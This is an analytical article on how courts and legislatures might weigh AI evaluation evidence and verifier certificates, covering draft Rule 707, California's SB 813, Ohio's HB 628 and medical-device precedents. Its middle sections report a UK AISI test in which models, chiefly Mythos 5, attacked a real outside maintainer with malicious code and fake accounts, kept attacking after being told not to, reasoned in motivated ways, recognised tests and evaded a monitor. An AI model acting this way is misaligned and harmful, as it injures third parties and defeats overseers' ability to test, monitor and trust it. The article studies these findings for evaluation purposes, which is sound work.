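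The committee's May 2026 redraft is a compromise. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the draft note advises judges to exclude the answer in most cases, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it has a low error rate.

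The redraft may give explanations too much credit. An expert can explain a system fluently and be wrong, whereas a low error rate in similar cases is direct evidence that the system works. But someone still has to say whether the cases were similar, and the other side can cross-examine an expert about that.

The committee did not publish the redraft. It decided to consult technologists first and scheduled a symposium for October 2026. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defense lawyers, proposed that the symposium consider whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial, once a judge has admitted it, with no expert to cross-examine. The draft note acknowledges that such testing would be difficult and suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes.

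The rule may never take effect. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve, after only 15 judges reported in a survey that they had dealt with them.

Rule 707 would not cover an evaluator who testifies about a model she has tested, because Rule 702 already applies to her as an expert. But the questions in the draft note suit her evidence well. Has anyone validated the process in circumstances similar to this case? Can someone else reproduce the output? Have people independent of the developer evaluated the system, and can the other side get access to it?

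### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs that AISI's *Incident Report* covers, a model acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

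In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

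Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when AISI disclosed the incident in August, it was not yet sure at what point the model had understood that its actions were real. AISI researchers tried to answer that question in a study published in October, and also tested whether other models would behave the same way.

### What a behavioral test can establish

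For the second question, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Runs | Tried to attack an outsider | Main stated reason for not attacking |
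|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

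This evidence does well on some of the *Daubert* factors. The claim that a model attacks outsiders in such exercises is testable, and the test did not support it for two of the eight models. Other researchers can repeat the test if they have the scenarios and access to the models. Outside review has begun, since AISI shared the transcripts of the original incident with Anthropic and is sharing them with METR.

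The error rate is harder to state because errors can enter in several ways, including by chance. If a model's true attack rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no attacks in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 runs, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so Opus 5.5's clean record is compatible with any rate up to roughly 1%. But the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises. If repeating an exercise adds no new information, *n* is effectively 100 and the limit rises to about 3%. Even a 1% rate would be far too high for a model that people use millions of times.

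Errors can also arise in deciding what counts as an attack. AISI had Opus 5 classify the transcripts, although Opus 5 was one of the models under test. A judge should ask how often its classifications match those of human reviewers, and whether it is lenient toward other Anthropic models. Rule 707 was meant to address this problem, but here an expert can testify about the software. The length of the test can also affect the result. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low.

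There are few standards to check such a test against, and evaluators have nothing like the detailed procedures that laboratories follow for DNA tests. The AI Security Institute describes tests for misalignment (a tendency to act against the intentions of the people in charge) as "still nascent." It considers them much harder than tests of ability, because the evaluator has to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, not just whether it could.

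The remaining question is whether results from these exercises carry over to ordinary use, which the courts call fit. AISI offers no evidence on how far its findings apply beyond hacking exercises. Evidence about one kind of misconduct may also reveal little about another. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had reported no confirmed research sabotage in four models. That result was reassuring about sabotage, but no one could have predicted from it how a model would treat a stranger's software project.

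Even identical scores can mean different things. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Those reasons sound better, but the model may have behaved well because it recognized the test.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It weakens good behavior as evidence, because a model that would misbehave in ordinary use can look the same in a test as one that never would. In the earlier invented example, testing caught 70 of 100 dangerous models, and a model that passed had a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous models recognized the test half the time and behaved well whenever they did, testing would catch only 35, and the chance would rise to about 7%.

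In only 2% of runs in AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at spotting tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

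A model can also recognize that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct. The test may then make the model look worse than it is, since attacking an imaginary person harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore be higher than it would be against real people, although the attacks still went beyond its assigned task.

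Still, evaluators shouldn't excuse bad behavior just because a model writes that nothing is real. Mythos 5 wrote this about a real person, and OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76% of its models' internal work, where the tasks were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in one. This seems right, and it means bad behavior in a test usually deserves more weight than good behavior.

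### What the model was told and what it wrote

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not show why they acted. Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was simulated, so it may have attacked because it honestly mistook a real person for a simulated one. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

AISI tested this by replaying the incident. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They had the model continue the task in a simulation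 from each version of the summary. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking, even in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

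The replays are the best part of the study, because they change one thing at a time and measure the result. They count heavily against the honest-mistake explanation, but several details limit what an expert could say about them in court:

- "Attacking" included preparing for an attack as well as attempting or completing one.
- The order not to attack was in a summary. Operators would usually put such an order in the model's main instructions, where it might have worked better.
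- The answers came from a separate conversation, so they do not show what the model was representing to itself while it worked.
- The wording of the question mattered. Asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models AISI compared said yes in situations where they often attacked anyway. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three.

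The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used such reasons more often than any other model they compared. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. It also argued that the exercise's designers would never make it attack a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Here it assumed that the designers wanted it to attack the maintainer at all. In another answer, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial.

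All the invalid reasons favored the conclusion that allowed Mythos 5 to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task. But the maintainer was a real person, so any argument that he or she was simulated was bound to look weak. Cases in which the target is simulated would be a useful control. If Mythos 5 argued just as badly that simulated people were real, the problem would be poor reasoning in general.

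*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning omitted one kind of influence on their answers. The researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and using a hint in a quiz is very different from attacking a stranger, so these figures can't serve as an error rate for Mythos 5. But they show that researchers can measure such omissions when they know the right answer in advance.

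Omissions from a model's reasoning are also hard to interpret. In the replays, models mentioned real-world harm in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. Bad reasoning can also mislead software that monitors it. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

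An expert could therefore reliably testify to what a model wrote. If she wanted to testify that the model acted because of what it wrote, a judge should ask for an experiment like the replays.

### Measurements from inside a model

Researchers can also look for signs of evaluation awareness that a model never puts into words, using interpretability tools that translate the model's internal activity into something people can read. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered the possibility that it was being tested without saying so.

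Anthropic applied a stricter measure to Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and an AI model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test seemed to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) finds the 43% hard to interpret because of confusing wording and incomplete results. The writer's more serious complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

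Readers need that estimate to know how much to discount a good result. Researchers can test for the effect by suppressing the internal pattern and checking whether the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehavior became more common. Internal measurements are therefore testable in *Daubert*'s sense, and they could become better evidence than written reasoning because a model may have less control over them.

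The error rate of these measurements is mostly unknown. The tool may misread the pattern, and the model that does the scoring may misread the tool's output. Nobody has an answer key showing when a model really recognized a test, although researchers can create partial ones by training models with known secrets. Usually only the developer can look inside its most advanced models, so an opposing expert can't repeat the measurement unless the developer or a court lets her. Under the factors in the draft note to Rule 707, this should count against admitting the measurement.

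### From what the model did to a verdict on it

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's study, and the two organizations largely agree about what happened. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs (21%). AISI's figure of 10 out of 122 runs (8%) includes runs by other models. A lawyer could truthfully quote either percentage, so a court should ask which runs it covers.

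Observers can only infer what Mythos 5 understood. AISI thinks it probably engaged in motivated reasoning, based on the replays and the one-sided arguments. The researchers admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic has those details, and it reached a similar view of Mythos 5's reasoning when it examined four other incidents. Anthropic reports that in those incidents a testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. That gave the model some basis for its mistake, but in AISI's replays Mythos 5 had 16 reasons to think otherwise.

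Anthropic also called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." Whether this is right depends partly on what dishonesty means. The transcript is enough to prove dishonesty if the word means creating false identities to mislead someone. But if dishonesty requires knowing that there is a real person to mislead, the judgment depends on the inference about what Mythos 5 understood, and a senator who quotes Anthropic's judgment should know that. An evaluator could report the false identities as fact, explain the case for motivated reasoning and its weaknesses, and let her readers decide whether to call the conduct dishonest.

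Each organization had an interest in the findings. AISI was investigating an incident in its own badly protected test, and a study of the model's failings draws attention away from AISI's. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though its harsh verdict is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest. The two organizations also shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. METR's review may add more if METR reaches its own conclusions before comparing them with the others'.

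### Judging the whole argument

A judge who screens each piece of evidence separately can miss what the studies show together, as Justice Stevens objected in *Joiner*. Engineers in dangerous industries often use a safety case instead, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each one. A reviewer can then see what the conclusion depends on and look for the weakest part of the argument.

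Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. It claims that severe misalignment running through a model's behavior without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely." Four narrower claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the training the models actually received, and an alignment assessment. Each narrower claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely."

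Combining the four into a stronger conclusion is legitimate if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of severe misalignment starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If four independent pieces of evidence each halve the odds, they become 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. But some of the evidence may share an assumption, such as that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. To take an extreme case, suppose all four pieces are worthless if the assumption is false, and that a reviewer who has seen everything still thinks there is a 30% chance that it is. The chance of misalignment is then

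0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 20% ≈ 7%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the one assumption that the studies share. A judge who checked each study separately could easily miss this, while a reviewer of the whole argument would have a good chance of catching it. One limitation of the argument that Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Small errors of description can matter as much as errors of logic. In April, Anthropic (2026) corrected its risk assessment for Mythos Preview three days after the document's date. According to the revised text, testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. A reader who had assumed they attacked the whole system would have had to lower her confidence in every conclusion based on that assumption.

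The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. AI developers write their own safety cases too, and a long, orderly document can make a weak argument look thorough.

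A second team with full access, paid to argue that the system is unsafe, would be a partial remedy, serving the same role as an opposing expert in a trial. Safety cases also don't remove the need to screen individual studies, because rearranging the claims can't fix a test that doesn't measure what it should. It makes sense to exclude the worst evidence first and then judge the rest together.

### What a technical gatekeeper could certify now

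A technical gatekeeper could certify quite a lot about Mythos 5 from AISI's evidence, provided she had checked the transcripts and classifications herself. The table pairs each finding with a broader claim that she could only report, stating her uncertainty.

| Could certify | Could only report with uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The tested version tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs of these exercises | How often it would do so in ordinary use |
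| It wrote that a real person was simulated | Whether this belief influenced what it did |
| It kept attacking in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications | Whether it understood that it could harm someone |
| Newer Anthropic models attacked less in the same exercises | Whether they are safer or better at recognizing tests |

She could not certify that any of the eight models is safe. No number of clean runs proves that a model will never attack, although one confirmed attack proves that it can, and evaluation awareness makes clean runs less informative. For Opus 5.5, she could certify only that AISI saw no attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 300 runs. She should add that, leaving evaluation awareness aside, this result is compatible with a rate of such attempts of 1% to 3% in similar exercises.

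Some of the uncertain claims could become certifiable after release. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on testing a model before release and more on releasing it in stages, watching it in use and renewing its authorization regularly. At each stage, evaluators could build a track record by checking their published predictions, at least for minor kinds of misconduct.

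## The legal effect of an evaluator's certificate

Legislatures have begun to decide what effect an evaluator's certificate about a model should have in court. Their proposals range from almost no effect to near-complete protection from lawsuits.

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood thinner, gets the wrong answer, and suffers internal bleeding. She sues the assistant's developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Four months earlier, an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a state approves to assess AI systems, had certified the assistant's medical advice. The developer had since received a dozen complaints about drug combinations and had not looked into them. Leaving the certificate aside, the jurors think there is a 65% chance that the developer was careless.

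### Five possible effects

If the certificate has no legal effect, the judge keeps it from the jury. The jurors decide whether the developer took reasonable care, whether the wrong answer caused the bleeding, and how much money the customer should get. The customer wins on the question of care, because a 65% probability is above the 50% threshold in most civil suits. The developer's engineers can still describe the tests they ran, but they can't tell the jury that an approved body was satisfied.

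If the certificate is admissible evidence, the jurors decide the same questions but also hear about it. The customer's lawyer can ask the verifier whether it tested drug combinations and who paid for its work. Depending on the answers, the jurors might lower their estimate to 60%, in which case the customer would still win, or to 45%, in which case she would lose.

A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care requires the jury to assume that the developer was careful until the customer brings enough evidence to the contrary. In a weak version, the presumption disappears once the customer offers evidence that a jury could believe. This changes very little, since anyone suing for negligence needs such evidence anyway. A strong version requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If that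 standard means about 75% certainty, the customer loses even if the jurors think the developer was 65% likely to have been careless.

An affirmative defense is a fact that wins the case for the defendant even if everything the plaintiff says is true. To use the certificate this way, the developer has to prove that it was valid when the customer asked her question. If the developer proves this, the customer loses even if the jurors are 95% sure that the developer was careless. The jurors decide only disputes about the certificate and any exceptions in the law, such as one for intentional harm.

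If the certificate is a complete bar, the judge dismisses the suit and no jury hears it. The customer would have to find a claim that the bar doesn't cover. An affirmative defense can also end the suit before it reaches a jury, because a judge can rule without a trial if nobody disputes the certificate.

The stronger the certificate's legal effect, the more the verifier decides the question of care instead of the jury. But the verifier made its judgment four months before the injury and knew nothing about the complaints.

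### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

California lawmakers considered three of these effects in about 18 months. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, from March 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private verifiers. A certificate from one of them would have been an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

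The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity." In its example, a company puts certified software into its self-driving cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then kills a pedestrian, the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also worried that companies would avoid looking for dangers in certified systems, because knowing about a danger might make the harm look intentional.

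The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had followed good safety standards, and the court could treat this as evidence of reasonable care. They described the law accurately. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand held the owners of these two tugs responsible because a whole industry can be less careful than it should be.

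McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This was close to the weak version, and the pharmacy customer could probably have overcome it with the complaints. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

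Lawmakers also removed the presumption when they gave the attorney general's role to a new state commission, and they later dropped the commission. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the bill. In July 2026, McNerney accepted an amendment on what an audit would mean in court, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9 includes that amendment with small changes.

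In lawsuits claiming that an AI system caused harm, the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit performed under a standard identified through the new law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." A developer therefore can't argue that the audit settles the case, though a plaintiff will find it hard to dismiss as irrelevant. A judge could still keep the audit from the jury, because California judges may exclude relevant evidence that is much more likely to mislead jurors than to help them.

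Two details limit the audit's usefulness to a developer. The law makes the fact of an audit relevant whatever its result, so the customer could probably use a critical audit against the developer. The law also defines an AI audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, so an auditor could confirm that the developer has a procedure for handling complaints without asking the assistant any questions about drugs.

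SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable. The state agency in charge must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. This notice is a sensible precaution against the gatekeeper effect, but jurors won't know about it unless someone in court tells them.

According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law takes effect on January 1. But the agency has until January 1, 2028, to write its criteria for verifiers, so there may be no approved verifiers until more than a year after the law takes effect. Even then, developers will have little legal reason to hire them. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive.

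### Ohio's stronger presumption

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would offer developers much more, a "rebuttable presumption against liability" for a verified AI system. To overcome it, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant engaged in misconduct listed in the bill and that this caused the injury. The list includes reckless behavior, misleading the verifier, failing to report newly discovered risks, and ignoring the verifier's instructions to fix a problem.

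Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. The pharmacy customer would lose if she proved only that a careful developer would have tested common drug combinations, however strong her proof. The ignored complaints might save her case if the verifier required the developer to report them and a report would have prevented her injury. Although the bill calls this a presumption, it works more like an affirmative defense with exceptions.

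HB 628 is more careful than the original SB 813 in limiting its presumption to injuries from risks that the verifier was licensed to check and did check. A cybersecurity certificate would not help the developer in the customer's case.

The bill is weaker on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Each organization that applies for a license would propose its own definition, and the attorney general would decide whether it is adequate. A private body and an elected official would therefore settle a question of values, and a jury that disagreed could do almost nothing. A licensed verifier could also change its technical requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object.

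Ohio probably won't enact the bill this year. The last hearing listed on the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page was on March 17, 2026. In November, Trau's (2026) *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline. Even if the bill passes, the Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the presumption to affect very few lawsuits at first.

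### Proposals that require outside assessment

Other states have moved more cautiously. Virginia has turned to studying independent verification, and Connecticut's SB 5 contains a pilot program. The trade association TechNet cited the Connecticut and Ohio plans when it opposed SB 813, warning that developers could face conflicting standards in different states.

Ohio's bill offers protection in court to attract volunteers. Several recent laws and proposals instead make assessments mandatory, so they don't need to offer that reward.

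| Law or proposal | Outside assessment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An audit every year | Enacted |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Independent evaluation every four months | In negotiation with the House |
| Great American AI Act | Checks by a licensed verifier twice a year | Discussion draft from June |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Evaluators would not need a license | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |

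Illinois is one of three states with laws on the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its auditors check whether a large developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own published safety plan. Massachusetts would go further by having independent evaluators test the models for catastrophic risks.

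The Massachusetts Senate put its provision into an economic development bill, but the House version has no AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators have had the bill since July 30 and that it will die if the two chambers don't agree by January 5. Anthropic supports the provision. OpenAI opposes it and has suggested annual audits like those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

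The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would direct a federal center to license verifiers and refer problems to the attorney general. It would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI, so the customer could probably still sue, though a developer might argue otherwise.

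A bad evaluation would have limited force under Anthropic's bill, because the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

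Some legislators want to make developers easier to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill from October that would help people harmed by AI systems recover damages.

### What happened with medical devices

American courts have dealt with a similar question about medical devices for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let a device onto the market after a thorough review, called premarket approval, or a much shorter one, called 510(k) clearance, and the two have very different legal effects.

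*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a procedure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for this approval. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the Riegels from suing under New York law over the catheter's design and labeling. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer violates the FDA's requirements.

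Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA weighs both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only justice who would have let all the claims continue, replied that Congress passed the law to protect patients and did not mean to take away their right to sue.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had failed because of a defective wire. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) process, in which reviewers spent about 20 hours on average, mainly checking whether a device was equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance did not show that the pacemaker was safe, since the older device might have been dangerous too. A certificate that an AI model is no riskier than its competitors would be open to the same objection.

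These cases suggest that a certificate should protect a developer only to the extent that the review behind it was thorough. Even a thorough AI assessment would differ from premarket approval, because the FDA is a public agency and most proposed AI verifiers are private. Manufacturers also need the FDA's permission before changing an approved device in ways that affect its safety, whereas AI developers update their models often, so a certificate can quickly go out of date.

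Even if clearance doesn't stop a lawsuit, a judge has to decide whether jurors may hear about the clearance. *In re C.R. Bard* (2016) concerned surgical mesh that had injured Donna Cisson. The trial judge did not let Bard, the manufacturer, tell jurors that it had followed the FDA's 510(k) clearance process, and they awarded her $2 million. A federal appeals court upheld his decision because clearance was weak evidence of safety, jurors might treat it as a finding of safety, and correcting that impression would take a long explanation of FDA procedure.

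Jurors who aren't told about a product's clearance may assume that no regulator ever looked at it. In a 2018 trial over a Bard filter for blood clots, Judge David Campbell let the jury hear about the 510(k) process. The jurors still found against Bard and awarded the patient $3.6 million. The verdict shows that evidence of clearance doesn't always win the case for the manufacturer, though one verdict can't show how jurors usually treat such evidence.

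California judges will face the same choice about AI audits. Because SB 813 makes an audit relevant, a judge who wants to exclude one will have to rely mainly on the danger of misleading the jury.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

Under the European Union's AI Act, if a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has requested and officially listed. Regulators can rebut the presumption with evidence. Developers of general-purpose models may rely on an approved code of practice until there is a harmonised standard for them, but following the code doesn't carry the same presumption.

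None of this determines whether an injured person gets compensation. A separate European law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If the pharmacy customer lived in Europe and proved that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent her kind of injury, the court would presume that the assistant was defective. A developer that followed the rule could cite its compliance as evidence, but the court would not presume that the assistant was safe.

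The AI Act also gives experts a role unrelated to certificates. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Union appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel in June 2026. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk, and the Commission then decides what to do. An alert can start an investigation, but it doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit.

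### Do presumptions make AI safer?

Supporters say presumptions give developers a reason to invite outside testing and tell them in advance what the law requires. One supporter is Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University who testified for Ohio's bill. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the goals for AI safety and license private regulators, which would compete to find ways to meet them. They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules and can't update them fast enough.

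Jurors' hindsight is another argument. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. Of those deciding in advance, 24% thought it should. But when other participants learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. A verifier who judges a system before anyone gets hurt avoids this bias, but misses whatever the developer learns later, such as the complaints about drug combinations.

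The main argument against strong presumptions is that they can reward developers for getting certified and then doing little else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pharmacy assistant has a 2% chance of causing $100 million in damages, so the developer expects to pay $2 million. Reviewing every complaint promptly would cost $0.3 million and halve the risk. Verification would cost $0.5 million. The table shows the developer's expected total cost, in millions of dollars, for each combination.

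| Share of liability the certificate removes | Do neither | Review complaints only | Get verified only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If the certificate removes only 10% of the developer's liability, the developer's cheapest choice is to review complaints and skip verification. If it removes 80%, the cheapest choice is to get verified and ignore complaints. The developer does both only if the certificate removes between 50% and 70%. With other numbers the range would be different or might not exist, and legislators can't measure any of these quantities precisely.

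The example assumes that verification doesn't reduce the risk. If the verifier required the developer to review complaints, the developer would do both even at 80%, because it couldn't get the certificate otherwise. The strongest reply to critics is therefore that verifiers will insist on the precautions that matter. Ohio's bill partly relies on this, since a developer that hid new risks or ignored a required fix could lose its protection.

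But verifiers can insist only on precautions they know about. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and add expertise. It also warns that designing evaluations that measure what they should is "notoriously difficult," that people's uses of a system are hard to predict, and that experts disagree about the main risks. While these problems remain, a strong presumption would make the legal result nearly certain even though the measurement behind it is uncertain.

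California's choice therefore looks right for now. A jury can give a good audit a lot of weight and a superficial one very little, which a fixed presumption doesn't allow. A presumption would be easier to justify if the risk were narrow and well understood, the certificate were tied to the exact version of the model, and new problems had to be reported. Even then, an injured person should be able to overcome the presumption by proving ordinary carelessness.

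### Who chooses and pays the verifier

A certificate deserves less weight if the developer picked the verifier. SB 813 allows a developer to pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the developer can still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency or leave one it finds too strict. The Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that verifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a verifier itself.

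The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which approved PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors reviewed procedures and documents but did not test the implants, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from them. An AI auditor who looks only at a developer's internal controls could miss a dangerous model in the same way.

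Evaluators need model access from developers as well as money. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to Stan. METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, which adds the risk that the model overlooked behavior it shared with them.

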